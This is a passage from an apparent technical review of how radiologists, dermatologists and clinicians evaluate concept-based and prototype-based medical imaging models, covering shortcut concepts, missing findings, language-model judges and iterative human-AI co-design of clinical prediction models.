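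The extraction program also misses some findings that the reports mention. It marks a concept as absent if the radiologist looked for the finding and ruled it out, didn't think it worth mentioning, or used a phrase that isn't on the program's list. Only the first case is evidence that the finding isn't there.

None of the three chest X-ray papers measures how often the reports omit a visible finding or how often a second radiologist would report something different. XpertXAI's recall of 0.88 is hard to interpret without those figures. The model has room to improve if a second radiologist reading the same X-rays would reproduce 95% of the reported concepts, but it may have learned the report writers' habits if that radiologist would reproduce only 80%.

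Barnett and colleagues planned for this problem by comparing their model's agreement with one radiologist to the agreement between physicians in earlier studies. The model matched the radiologist's margin labels on 83% of 78 test images (95% confidence interval 75% to 92%). The comparison uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. If two readers agree on 70% of masses and would agree on 34% by chance, kappa is (0.70 − 0.34) ÷ (1 − 0.34), or about 0.55.

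VinDr-CXR, another public collection of chest X-rays, already provides a reference that doesn't depend on reports, because radiologists drew boxes around abnormalities on the images. Rafferty and colleagues used 921 of these X-rays to test the heat maps, which often missed the marked regions. They didn't test XpertXAI's concepts on them.

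## Radiologists' ratings of concepts and prototypes

XpertXAI, whose explanations for 60 chest X-rays were rated by a radiologist, has 17 concepts. The chest X-ray model that Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *CLEAR* has 368,294. That is too many to check, so they asked three radiologists to rate only the concepts with the most influence on each diagnosis. The radiologists considered nearly all of them relevant. The main exception was for the label enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened outline of the heart and the structures around it), where the model had learned a shortcut made up of real findings.

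### How CLEAR scores an X-ray

Han and colleagues trained two networks, one for images and one for text, on 873,342 X-rays and their reports. Each network turns its input into 768 numbers. Training makes the numbers for an X-ray similar to those for its own report and different from those for other reports. A language model then split the summary sections of reports into short observations. For example, it split "Elevated right hemidiaphragm. Tiny left pleural effusion. No signs of pneumonia" into three. Removing duplicates left 368,294 observations.

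To score a new X-ray, the program calculates how similar the X-ray's 768 numbers are to those of every observation, which gives 368,294 concept scores. A second language model has converted the wording of each observation into 4,096 numbers, which are similar for phrases with similar meanings. The program multiplies each observation's 4,096 numbers by its concept score and adds up the results, which gives 4,096 numbers for the X-ray. A final layer has one weight for each of these numbers for each label.

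These steps are all sums and products, so one can rearrange them:

label score = sum over all observations of (concept score × importance)

importance = sum of (the observation's 4,096 numbers × the label's 4,096 weights)

In an invented example with two numbers per concept instead of 4,096, suppose "enlarged heart" is (1.0, 0.1), "cardiac silhouette enlarged" is (0.9, 0.2) and "small effusion" is (0.1, 1.0). If the weights for cardiomegaly are 2.0 and −0.5, their importances are 1.95, 1.70 and −0.30.

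For a given label, an observation's importance depends only on its wording, and two phrases for the same finding get almost the same importance. The ten most important of the 368,294 observations may therefore all describe one finding. The *CLEAR* supplement lists 47 observations selected for a smaller, concept bottleneck version of the model, and five of them describe an enlarged heart.

About 30 of the 47 describe a change, such as worsening or improvement, which a single X-ray can't show. Han and colleagues addressed comparisons with earlier X-rays in their replies to reviewers, reproduced in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*. They counted comparison language, such as "compared to", in only 0.40% of observations, against 14.2% of the original summaries, but that count appears to leave out words like "worsened".

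### Three radiologists and 130 concepts

The rating study answered a reviewer's objection. The reviewer argued that even if a model displays its concepts, radiologists still have to decide whether these come from valid findings or from artifacts such as position markers and devices. Han and colleagues took the 10 most important observations for each of 13 labels and showed the resulting 130 pairs of concept and label to three radiologists in random order. The radiologists had 9, 10 and 15 years of experience and worked independently. They put each pair into one of three categories:

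- Diagnostically relevant: the concept directly supports the diagnosis.
- Clinically valid but non-specific: the concept is a real finding but not specific to this diagnosis.
- Dataset artifact or shortcut: the concept reflects imaging artifacts, position markers, devices or the habits of an institution.

| Label | Relevant | Valid but non-specific | Artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, cardiomegaly, edema, fracture, pleural effusion, pneumonia, pneumothorax, support devices | 100% each | 0% | 0% |
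| Consolidation, lung opacity | 96.7% each | 3.3% each | 0% |
| Lung lesion | 86.7% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Other pleural disease | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 20.0% | 80.0% | 0% |
| Average | 89.8% | 10.2% | 0% |

The percentages correspond to 350 relevant and 40 non-specific ratings out of 390. Enlarged cardiomediastinum accounts for 24 of the 40.

Agreement among the three radiologists was high, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.749. Because most concepts were relevant, raters who assigned categories at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 82% of the time. The reported kappa implies that the radiologists agreed unanimously on 121 of the 130 pairs and split two to one on the other nine.

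High relevance was easy to achieve because most of the labels are themselves findings that radiologists write in reports. A relevant concept can simply repeat the label, as "effusion" did in XpertXAI's list. Relevance would be harder to judge for a diagnosis such as cancer, which the X-ray doesn't settle. The "support devices" label also fits poorly with the third category, since it is the only label for which a device is the right answer.

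All 130 concepts the radiologists rated came from CLEAR, so the 89.8% figure has no baseline. Including concepts from another model, or concepts drawn at random from the 368,294, would have shown how readily the radiologists called a concept relevant.

### A shortcut made of real findings

Han and colleagues had already had trouble detecting enlarged cardiomediastinum. CheXzero, an earlier chest X-ray model, detected it with an AUROC of 0.896 without any training on labels, by comparing each X-ray with the phrases "enlarged cardiomediastinum" and "no enlarged cardiomediastinum". When Han and colleagues trained a layer of weights on labelled X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, which should have improved detection, CheXzero's AUROC fell to 0.728. CLEAR's also fell, to 0.727.

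Unlike CheXzero, CLEAR provides a list of concepts that can be checked for the reason. Most of the highest-ranked concepts for enlarged cardiomediastinum described atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung. Only two described the mediastinum, which matches the radiologists' 20%. Han and colleagues then compared the training X-rays with and without the label and found that they differed most in the concepts of atelectasis and effusion. The model had learned to associate the label with atelectasis.

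Using atelectasis to predict the label can improve a model's results during training but cause errors afterwards. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of 1,000 training X-rays have the label, and atelectasis appears in 60 of those 100 and in 180 of the other 900. The label then applies to 25% of X-rays with atelectasis and about 5% of those without, so a model that raises its score whenever it detects atelectasis will do well on these X-rays. At a hospital where the two don't occur together, the model will raise false alarms in patients who have atelectasis and a normal mediastinum, and it will underestimate the risk in patients with a wide mediastinum and clear lungs.

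To correct the model, Han and colleagues kept only the 49,167 observations about the mediastinum, 13% of the total, and refitted the final layer without changing the networks that produce the concept scores. AUROC rose from 0.727 to 0.784.

The gain is meaningful, but the corrected model is still far below the 0.896 that CheXzero reached without labels. Han and colleagues report a variation of only 0.001 between 20 training runs, but all the runs used the same 500 test patients, and an AUROC from 500 X-rays can easily be off by 0.04. Comparing two versions on the same X-rays reduces that uncertainty but doesn't remove it. Keeping 49,167 randomly chosen observations would show how much of the gain comes from choosing the right ones.

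Han and colleagues also report that the corrected model's most important concepts are now all mediastinal, which was inevitable because the developers had deleted all the others. Atelectasis could still affect the result through the remaining scores, which the image network produces. If the network's 768 numbers for X-rays with atelectasis tend to resemble those for the phrase "widened mediastinum", the model could still be using the old shortcut, which would be a form of leakage. One could test for this by checking whether, among patients with a normal mediastinum, the corrected model still gives higher scores to those with atelectasis.

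The radiologists classified none of the atelectasis concepts as artifacts, which was correct under the study's definitions. The third category was called "dataset artifact or shortcut", but its definition covered only things that aren't findings, and atelectasis is a finding visible on the film. It is a shortcut only for this label, because it predicts the label in the training data without being evidence for it. A rating of 0% therefore rules out non-findings such as position markers among the top 10 concepts, but not the possibility that the model combines real findings in an unsound way.

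In the revised paper, Han and colleagues nevertheless cite the ratings as evidence of "clinically meaningful reasoning rather than shortcuts". Elsewhere in their reply, they interpret the 80% more carefully, as independent support for the problem they had found by computer. A high share of non-specific concepts is a good reason to investigate a label, but it doesn't show what is wrong. The label for other pleural disease had 33% non-specific concepts, which Han and colleagues attribute to the label being a catch-all for several conditions.

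The removal experiment was a response to the same reviewer, who had called CLEAR's interpretability "conceptual rather than actionable". The reviewer also objected to the claim that every prediction was "traceable" to specific observations, since the model only measures how similar an image is to a phrase. Han and colleagues agreed, and now describe predictions as "decomposable into weighted contributions". They also acknowledge that the model doesn't verify whether a concept corresponds to anything at a particular place in the image. The reviewer accepted the revision but still considered the method close to earlier ones.

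### Concepts the radiologists never saw

The CLEAR ratings, like the XpertXAI ratings, measure relevance. The three radiologists had no category for a finding that was missing from the top 10. A label whose 10 concepts were all versions of "large effusion" would have scored 100%, even if they left out other findings a radiologist would look for.

Han and colleagues checked the vocabulary in a similar way, after a reviewer worried that the language model might have invented observations or reversed negations when it split up the reports. The three radiologists compared 50 observations with their source reports and rated 97.3% as faithful, 2.7% as partially faithful and none as invented. With a sample of 50, the true rate of invented observations could be nearly 6%, or more than 20,000 of the 368,294. A bigger limitation for judging completeness is that the radiologists checked only whether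 each observation was in the report. They did not check whether each finding in the report had become an observation, so a language model that skipped every third finding would have passed.

The vocabulary is large enough that it probably contains a phrase for almost any finding radiologists commonly report, but the model can still fail to detect a finding on the list. Han and colleagues tested CLEAR, without training it on labels, on 55 findings in PadChest, a Spanish collection. The AUROC was 0.97 for pleural effusion and 0.94 for a pulmonary mass, but only 0.67 for nodules, which can be an early sign of lung cancer, and below 0.60 for 14 of the 55 findings. How well CLEAR detected findings could not affect the relevance ratings.

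To find out what is missing from a model's concepts, researchers would have to question radiologists before showing them the concepts. Radiologists who read the model's list first are likely to think mainly of the findings on it. For each label, several radiologists would independently write down the findings they look for. The researchers would merge synonyms and keep, say, every finding that at least two radiologists named. Other radiologists would then match this list with the model's most important concepts, and the model's coverage would be the share of the list that has a match.

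For pneumothorax, the expected signs might be a visible line at the edge of the lung, no lung markings beyond it, an unusually deep angle between the ribs and the diaphragm, and a shifted mediastinum. CLEAR's supplement includes four observations about pneumothorax. They say that one has become smaller with a chest tube in place, that one has resolved, that a small one is improving, and that none remains after the removal of a tube. These would cover none of the four signs, because they name the diagnosis instead of the evidence for it. Two of them also mention the chest tube, which is a treatment. A model that recognised the tube would do well on treated patients and might miss the untreated ones, who need the diagnosis most. (The radiologists rated a different list for pneumothorax, drawn from the same vocabulary, and found all of it relevant.)

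An unmatched finding could be missing from the vocabulary, listed but not detected, or detected but not used for the label. Checking the vocabulary, the concept scores and the concept importances in turn would show which of these happened.

The radiologists' lists could also be incomplete. If one radiologist names 10 findings and another names 8, with 6 in common, they have named 12 between them. A standard ecological method for estimating an animal population from two overlapping samples would put the total at 10 × 8 ÷ 6, or about 13. That is probably too low, since radiologists with similar training tend to forget the same things.

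Researchers who prefer to show raters the model's list could at least measure how well raters notice gaps. They could delete a few important concepts from some of the lists and ask every rater what is missing. If the raters noticed only a third of the deleted concepts, their failure to mention other gaps would be weak evidence that the model's list is complete.

### Prototypes in brain scans

In *PIPNet3D*, De Santi, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) asked radiologists about prototypes instead of named concepts, and tested the effect of removing those the radiologists disagreed with. Their model classifies brain MRI scans as showing Alzheimer's disease or normal cognition. It extends PIP-Net to three dimensions, so each prototype is a small block of the brain. They used 550 scans, 243 with Alzheimer's disease and 307 without, and trained five models, each on a different four-fifths of the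 patients. The models ended up with 10, 11, 5, 5 and 4 prototypes.

Two radiologists in Marburg rated all 35 prototypes on a six-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. De Santi and colleagues counted a prototype as coherent if the two ratings averaged at least 3.5. The table gives the share of coherent prototypes, averaged over the five models.

| Statement the radiologists rated | All | Alzheimer's prototypes | Normal prototypes |
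|---|---|---|---|
| The region is one that Alzheimer's typically affects | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| The block looks abnormal if it counts towards Alzheimer's, and not if it counts towards normal | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| The model's prediction from this block is correct | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The radiologists agreed well, with intraclass correlations between 0.76 and 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement). They saw each prototype only in the training scan that matched it best. In other patients, a prototype might match a different pattern in the same place.

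According to the figures for each model, four of the 35 prototypes had an incoherent pattern, three for Alzheimer's disease and one for normal cognition. In the normal one, both radiologists saw enlarged ventricles. Enlargement of these fluid-filled spaces in the brain can be a sign of Alzheimer's, but the model was treating it as evidence of normal cognition. De Santi and colleagues suggest that Alzheimer's prototypes with little visible abnormality could be mistakes or reflect patterns that people can't see.

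Switching off the prototypes with incoherent patterns left average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) at 82%. Specificity stayed at 88%, sensitivity fell from 76% to 74%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. An ordinary network of the same type had a balanced accuracy of 80%.

Encouragingly, a clinician can remove an objectionable prototype without an obvious drop in performance, but this was a weak test. Four of the models lost one prototype each and the fifth lost none. Ten prototypes in regions that Alzheimer's doesn't typically affect could stay if their pattern was coherent. With about 110 test scans per model, a drop of a few percentage points would have been hard to detect.

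De Santi and colleagues invited the radiologists to comment on the clues within each block but didn't ask which regions the models had overlooked. One of the five models has a single prototype for Alzheimer's disease, which received passing ratings on all three statements. The researchers had also mapped every prototype to a standard atlas of brain regions to measure how many regions it mixed together. They could have calculated coverage by comparing that map with a list of the regions a radiologist would inspect.

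The paper describes the model as "complete by design" in yet another sense, meaning that the displayed prototypes and weights account for the model's entire final calculation. A model with one irrelevant prototype would also be complete in this sense. Models that detected more prototypes per scan had higher F1 scores, with a correlation of 0.91. This is consistent with larger sets covering more of the disease, but the result is based on five models trained on overlapping data.

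### Why benign masses are harder to explain

*Human-aligned Deep Learning* reports that the radiologist who reviewed a ProtoPNet for breast masses could penalise omissions. The model classified mammograms from CBIS-DDSM as benign or malignant with an AUROC of 0.72.

In one task, the radiologist compared the most active patch in each of 30 test images with the prototype it had matched. She considered 20 of the 30 pairs clinically similar and gave an average score of 3.2 out of 5. With so few images, the true share could be anywhere from about 49% to 81%. The thesis suggests that her judgments differed from the network's because she was drawing on experience with other examinations and biopsies, while the network had only images and their labels.

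In another task, she rated whole explanations, each made up of the two best-matching prototypes. She was told to give a low score if the explanation highlighted irrelevant regions or failed to highlight regions she would focus on. The CLEAR and PIPNet3D studies lacked the second condition. She found the explanations convincing 89% of the time for masses the model classified as malignant, with an average score of 4.1, and 50% of the time for those it classified as benign, with an average score of 2.8.

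The thesis attributes the difference to how radiologists work. One suspicious stretch of margin, even in one view, is enough to recall a patient. Before calling a mass benign, a radiologist has to examine the whole margin in both views and rule out overlapping tissue. Two patches can therefore justify "malignant" but can hardly justify "benign", which depends on finding nothing suspicious anywhere. De Santi and colleagues observed something similar in the brain, where most badly located prototypes belonged to the normal class. They suggest that the training method forces the model to find positive evidence for a class defined by the absence of abnormalities.

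If a model has no concept for one sign of cancer, a malignant reading based on another sign is therefore still justified, but every benign reading is weaker because the model hasn't checked for the first sign.

The instructions combined wrong and missing patches in one score, so a 2 for a benign mass could mean either fault or both. Separate scores would have distinguished them with almost no extra work. The thesis also acknowledges that a single radiologist isn't enough, given how much readers differ.

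### Language models as judges

Radiologists' ratings are expensive, and sparse autoencoders produce far more features than CLEAR's radiologists rated. At 30 seconds each, rating 16,000 features would take one radiologist more than 130 hours. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 therefore use a language model both to name the features and to judge the names.

In the study by Wesp and colleagues, MedGemma, a medical language model that accepts images, did both jobs. It usually picked the right name for a feature from five options. But the four wrong names came from other features chosen at random, so it could often succeed just by recognizing that the images showed a pelvis and not a head. A harder test would offer names for similar features, such as the left and right kidney.

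*MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) also used MedGemma both to name features and to judge the names, on chest X-rays. Its sparse autoencoder re-expresses the 512 numbers that an existing network, MedCLIP, produces for each X-ray. As judge, MedGemma received a feature's name and an equal mix of X-rays that did and didn't activate the feature, and had to tell them apart. It was right more than 70% of the time for 21 distinct names, compared with two for MedCLIP's original numbers. The autoencoder has 16 times as many features, which explains part of the difference, but a larger proportion of its features also scored well.

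A good score in this test means that a feature's name fits the images, but not that the feature represents a single finding or that a doctor should want to use it in a diagnosis. One feature with an accuracy of 73% has a name that combines a severe pneumothorax, air under the skin, and "multiple lines/tubes in place". A radiologist would want to know whether the feature responds to the disease or to the tubes, and the judge's task doesn't show which.

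Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, examined 16,384 features of MAIRA-2, a model that drafts chest X-ray reports. They had GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, name each feature from 50 examples and then predict from the name whether the feature would be active in 200 new ones. They gave GPT-4o only text because other researchers had questioned its reliability on chest X-rays. Only 288 features (1.8%) had an F1 score above 0.75, while 46% scored below 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

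A feature for the use of the word "however" in findings scored 0.93, among the highest scores. It would hardly count as relevant to any disease by the standards radiologists used for CLEAR. The score measures how predictable a feature is from its name, so a writing habit can score as high as an effusion.

These scores are not evidence that the judges agree with radiologists. Wesp and colleagues and Renzulli and colleagues both say that their features still need expert review, and Bouzid and colleagues' scores come from GPT-4o alone. The closest evidence from the studies described here is the check of CLEAR's vocabulary, in which radiologists approved nearly all the observations a language model had extracted. But that model was copying statements from a report, not judging what an image shows or whether a finding supports a diagnosis.

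Researchers could measure agreement fairly simply by having radiologists and a language model rate the same few hundred concepts, then comparing the kappa between the model and the radiologists with the kappa among the radiologists. Percentage agreement would be misleading, because a judge that called every concept relevant would match 89.7% of the individual ratings in the CLEAR study but have a kappa of zero. It would also have approved all the atelectasis concepts.

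## Case studies of clinicians finding missing concepts

The radiologists who rated CLEAR's concepts did not have to identify missing ones. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, did look for missing concepts in a model that predicts kidney injury after surgery, and found that it had none for the type of operation. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari et al., 2026) describes this case and a second one on head injuries in children. Both models are CBMs, but they use clinical notes instead of images, and each concept is a yes-or-no question about the patient.

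### A search that clinicians redirect

The procedure, called HACHI, alternates between a language model that searches for concepts and a team that reviews them. The language model first condenses every note into key phrases, and a statistical model selects the phrases most closely associated with the outcome. The language model then uses these phrases and its general medical knowledge to write candidate questions, such as whether the patient has a history of smoking, and answers them for every patient. The program tries replacing one of the current concepts with each candidate, and keeps the best candidate if it raises the AUROC on validation patients. It then does the same for the next concept in the list.

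The team reviews the result on a web page that shows the chosen concepts, the answers for each patient, the patients the model got wrong, and its performance on held-out patients. After a meeting, the data scientists turn the clinicians' comments into new instructions or code, and the search starts again.

### A model with no surgical concepts

The kidney team consisted of an anaesthesiologist, a clinical data analyst and two data scientists. They used preoperative anaesthesia notes for 800 patients who developed acute kidney injury within seven days of general surgery and 800 who didn't. They allowed the model ten concepts because the Kheterpal model, an established risk score, uses 11 features.

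| Round | What the team changed beforehand | AUROC, January 2016 to March 2024 | AUROC, April to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing (default instructions) | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 2 | Included surgical factors, asked for more specific concepts, gave the clinician's suggestions as examples | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 3 | Required precise definitions with examples, included medications | 0.73 | 0.76 |

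The first ten concepts included renal impairment, diabetes and a high white blood cell count. All ten described the patient, because the default instructions asked only for patient characteristics. The team noted that the type of surgery often affects the risk more. A longer search would probably not have found surgical concepts, since the instructions excluded them from the candidates.

In the second round, four of the ten concepts concerned the operation: exploratory laparotomy (opening the abdomen to look for a problem), high-risk surgery, a need for blood transfusion during surgery, and minimally invasive surgery, which lowers the predicted risk. AUROC rose by 0.10, and by 0.16 in the later patients. The surgical concepts may not account for the whole gain, because the team made three changes at once. The clinician had also suggested example factors for the language model, including the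 patient's functional capacity, the length of the operation and arrival from intensive care.

The team next objected to the wording. Two clinicians could answer a vague question differently for the same patient, so the third round's version of "high-risk surgery" gave examples, such as major abdominal surgery or an expected blood loss of more than 500 ml. Feng and colleagues suggest that more precise concepts produced more consistent answers and therefore a higher AUROC. However, AUROC on the later patients fell slightly, from 0.77 to 0.76, which doesn't support this explanation. Precise wording may still make the model more reliable in clinical use. Having two clinicians answer both versions of the questions for the same patients would test that directly.

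The clinician also noted that the patients' home medications were missing and suspected that they mattered, and the team told the language model to consider them. Still, none of the ten final concepts is a medication. Medications may add little once the model accounts for kidney and heart disease, the notes may record them poorly, or stronger predictors may have filled all ten places.

To imitate an expert who never revises their first list, the researchers asked OpenEvidence, an AI service for medical questions, for likely predictors. A model using the resulting 30 concepts had an AUROC of 0.70 in the earlier patients and 0.67 in the later ones. The model using the ten reviewed concepts reached 0.76 in the later patients. This supports repeated review, but it doesn't show how well a human expert's first list would have done, because OpenEvidence wrote the 30 concepts.

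### Wrong concepts in a head-injury model

The head-injury model predicts which children in an emergency department have a traumatic brain injury, to help doctors decide who needs a CT scan. One paediatric emergency clinician, a data analyst and three data scientists worked on it. They started with 400 children with a brain injury and 400 without, from the Oakland and Mission Bay hospital campuses, and limited the model to five concepts.

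The first round's AUROC of 0.92 surprised the team, and two of the concepts were unacceptable. One was "brain bleed", which doctors usually know about only after a scan, but many of the children had come from another hospital with a diagnosis already in their notes. The other was whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score for consciousness. Whether it is mentioned depends on how staff write notes as well as on the child's condition. The team removed children with earlier scan results, which left 304 with a brain injury, and required every concept to be about the patient. AUROC fell to 0.90, but the model suited its purpose better.

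In the second round, a normal score on the coma scale raised the predicted risk in children aged two or older. The team responded by accepting only concepts whose weights had the sign the language model predicted. This rule prevents implausible weights, but it doesn't explain why they arose, and it relies on a language model for a judgement the clinician could have made.

The third round's concepts looked reasonable and AUROC stayed at 0.90, so the team planned one last round. They compared the two campuses only at that point, and AUROC was 0.93 at Oakland but 0.71 at Mission Bay. Oakland had contributed three times as many patients, and loss of consciousness, the strongest concept, separated injured from uninjured children well there but not at Mission Bay. After the team weighted the campuses equally, AUROC was 0.93 at Oakland, 0.80 at Mission Bay and 0.91 overall.

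The final concepts are loss of consciousness, altered mental status, headache, head trauma and a normal gait. The team learned from the language model's answers why "head trauma" was on the list, which had seemed odd for children with head injuries. In about 5% of cases, staff suspected an injury that nobody had witnessed and had no reliable history, for example because the child had been abandoned.

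None of the reported feedback for this model concerns a missing finding, although the final list has obvious gaps. PECARN, the most widely used rule for these decisions, includes loss of consciousness, altered mental status, a severe mechanism of injury, scalp haematoma and skull fracture. The final list includes only the first two. The third round's list included a haematoma at the back of the head, but the fourth round's doesn't. The team set the list's length at five concepts before the first round, so the search can add a concept only by removing another.

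The final model still outperforms PECARN on these patients, with an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.75 and higher specificity at the same sensitivity. These results are averages over all the children. For a child with signs of a skull fracture who never lost consciousness, the model has no concept representing the main reason for concern.

### Asking dermatologists what changed

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. None of the five has a concept list for clinicians to review. Two of them, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, are smartphone apps. DeepDerm and ModelDerm come from academic research, and SIIM-ISIC is modeled on the winner of a 2020 competition. The journal version of the paper is *Auditing the inference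 processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

For each classifier, the researchers trained a second network that takes a photograph of a lesion and produces two altered versions, one that the classifier labels benign and one that it labels malignant. These counterfactual images show how the photograph would have to differ for the prediction to change. The training penalises unrealistic images and large departures from the original, so the two versions should differ mainly in features that affect the classifier.

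Two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years of experience, then compared the versions without knowing which was which or which classifier was involved. For each pair, they decided which image looked more like a melanoma and described the differences. Each dermatologist described their first 100 pairs in their own words. The researchers grouped these descriptions into a menu of attributes for the remaining pairs, and the dermatologists could still add new attributes.

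The study used 100 dermoscopic images, taken through a magnifying instrument, and 92 ordinary clinical photographs. With five classifiers, that made 960 pairs. Each set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so each dermatologist spent roughly 24 hours on the task. The table lists some of the attributes they named.

| Attribute | Effect on the classifiers | Standing in dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Established sign |
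| Atypical pigment network | Towards malignant in three classifiers | Established sign |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards malignant | Established sign |
| Blue-white veil | Towards malignant, most clearly in SIIM-ISIC | Specific sign of melanoma |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Differs between classifiers | In no melanoma guideline |
| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually towards benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant in photographs | No established use found |
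| Pinker surrounding skin | Differs between classifiers | No established use found |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards malignant in photographs | No established use found |

To test one of these effects directly, the researchers digitally changed the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images in their collection. Making the images pinker shifted DeepDerm's predictions toward benign and Scanoma's toward malignant, as the dermatologists' descriptions had implied. A change of lighting or camera could therefore affect a diagnosis. The researchers couldn't confirm most of the other attributes this way, because no existing tool could reliably change a feature such as the pigment network without changing anything else.

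The first account of the audit treated the brown spots as an attribute of debatable relevance. DeGrave's dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), added that they could be sun damage and cited a later study in which melanomas had sun-damaged surroundings more often than benign moles did. The expert list may therefore be the incomplete one here. If the researchers had deleted every attribute missing from the guidelines, they might have removed a valid sign.

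This kind of audit is better at finding the features a classifier uses than those it lacks. Comparing the dermatologists' descriptions with a diagnostic checklist, such as the ABCD rule for melanoma (asymmetry, border, colour and diameter), could suggest which features are missing. The paper reports uneven borders as a distinctive influence on one classifier and doesn't discuss asymmetry or diameter. But DeGrave warns that image-generating networks of this type have difficulty making large geometric changes, such as altering a lesion's size. If the generator can't enlarge a lesion, the dermatologists can't tell from its images whether size matters to the classifier.

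Nobody revised the five classifiers after the audit. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), co-author Roxana Daneshjou says finding such problems gives developers the chance to correct them. She suggests the training images might have included many melanomas that happened to be on hairy skin. A simple test would be to compare how often hair appears in the benign and malignant training images.

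### Additions from literature, guidelines and reports

Several developers have tried to fill gaps with concepts from written medical knowledge, which takes less of clinicians' time. Wang, Hou and Chen (2024), in *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis*, first built a model that learned additional concepts without names. The model compares image features with an encoded phrase for each annotated concept, and with a learned string of numbers for each additional one. A clinician can see which part of an image activates such an additional concept but has to guess what the concept means, so the additions resemble the side channel in the appendicitis model.

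In a later version with the same title, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) take additional concepts from a bank compiled from medical literature. The model learns these together with expert-annotated concepts. The reader now gets a medical term, which is a clear improvement. The abstract reports better concept detection and diagnosis than earlier methods, but mentions no clinician who checked the additions. Unless someone annotates images for the added concepts, nobody can measure how reliably the model detects them.

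Harmanani and colleagues used clinical guidelines to enrich the training data for their model, MedCBR, but didn't add concepts to its list. A vision-language model wrote a short report for each training image, using the image, the concepts annotators had marked as present, the diagnosis, and a ChatGPT summary of BI-RADS. MedCBR then learned to match images with these reports and to predict concepts and diagnoses.

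Adding the reports raised the diagnostic AUROC from 0.936 to 0.942 on ultrasound and from 0.832 to 0.840 on mammograms. These gains are about as large as the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.004 and 0.007). The reports could also contain invented findings. The vision-language model received the diagnosis, so it could have described a malignant mass as "spiculated" just because the word fit that diagnosis.

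A radiologist reviewed only the explanations the system produced for 20 cases per dataset, not the reports used in training. Such reviews can also miss errors, because an explanation can follow the guideline perfectly and still be based on findings that aren't in the image. The radiologist gave MedGemma, which worked without MedCBR's concept predictions, 100% on both datasets for interpreting concepts and for combining them, but MedGemma detected only 35% of the cancers on ultrasound and 45% on mammograms.

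For CT scans, *Auditable CT Phenotyping Through Report-derived Radiological Observations* describes a vocabulary of 376,194 observations that a program extracted from radiology reports. Its model predicts 221 diagnoses and other conditions coded in patients' health records. For each condition, the researchers ranked the observations by how closely they matched the model's learned weights. One phrase about calcium in the aorta and coronary arteries ranked first for 20 conditions, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depressive disorder. The paper suggests that such phrases may reflect age and general ill health.

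The researchers then restricted the model to observations that met clinicians' rules for each condition, and excluded mentions of drains, catheters and stents. This resembles the correction of CLEAR's label for enlarged cardiomediastinum, but covers 86 conditions. Average AUROC in held-out patients was 0.751 with the restricted lists and 0.741 with the full vocabulary. AUROC rose for 55 conditions and fell for 31. The median restricted list had 1,744 observations, less than 0.5% of the total.

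So the change removed concepts and added none. The model doesn't need irrelevant observations to maintain its average accuracy, but the remaining ones may not cover each disease. For congestive heart failure, the pleural effusion phrases among the top observations are all left-sided variants of one template. A developer could group the retained observations by finding and check whether each finding in the clinicians' rules has a noticeable weight. This check would be pointless for some of the 221 conditions, such as hypernatraemia (high blood sodium), which has no sign on CT.

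### Who reviews, and when they stop

The number of reviewers affects which gaps are found. Each of Feng and colleagues' teams had one clinician, so the studies had no disagreements between clinicians. The researchers acknowledge that a different team might have arrived at other concepts. A surgeon might have noticed the missing operation type sooner than an anaesthesiologist, and a nephrologist might have insisted on including medications.

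DeGrave and colleagues used different rules to handle different disagreements between their two dermatologists. They discarded an image during screening if either dermatologist saw an artefact in it. The dermatologists agreed on how to group their free-text descriptions, and the researchers averaged their observations of each attribute. DeGrave reports in his dissertation that the two usually agreed on whether an attribute mattered and in which direction, but not on how often it appeared.

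Averaging the two experts' rates makes sense for estimating how common an attribute is, but less so for finding missing concepts. An attribute that one expert notices in 60% of pairs and the other never notices has the same average as one that both notice in 30%. The first attribute may need specialist knowledge to recognise, and a rule that required both experts to name it would discard it. To find missing concepts, it seems better to keep every attribute that either expert names and ask a third expert to examine those that only one named.

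Neither co-design team appears to have had a fixed rule for stopping. Each round took one to two hours, and the teams stopped after three or four rounds, when they considered the model satisfactory. This approach is risky, since the head-injury model's concepts already looked reasonable when the team discovered that it performed poorly at Mission Bay. A team could decide in advance which hospitals, patient groups and categories of findings to check, and continue until it has checked them all.

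The team could also count how many new missing concepts clinicians find in each batch of cases. If clinicians review 60 randomly chosen patients and find no new missing concept, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of patients would reveal one to the same reviewers. The sample could still miss a rare but dangerous finding, so the team would need to review extra cases of uncommon forms of the disease.

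### Hindsight and features without names

The HACHI web page shows which patients the model misclassified, and their notes are a sensible place to look for missing concepts. But a reviewer who knows that a patient developed kidney injury can nearly always find something in the notes to explain it. If 8 of 20 missed patients have sleep apnoea, for example, that suggests a missing concept only if sleep apnoea is less common among similar patients who had no kidney injury. Reviewers could read a mix of notes from both groups without knowing the outcomes, list what they would want the model to consider, and only then see its errors.

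Testing a revision on the same patients who prompted it also tends to overstate the gain. The kidney team avoided this by testing all three rounds on patients from a later period. The reports on the other models describe less demanding tests or none.

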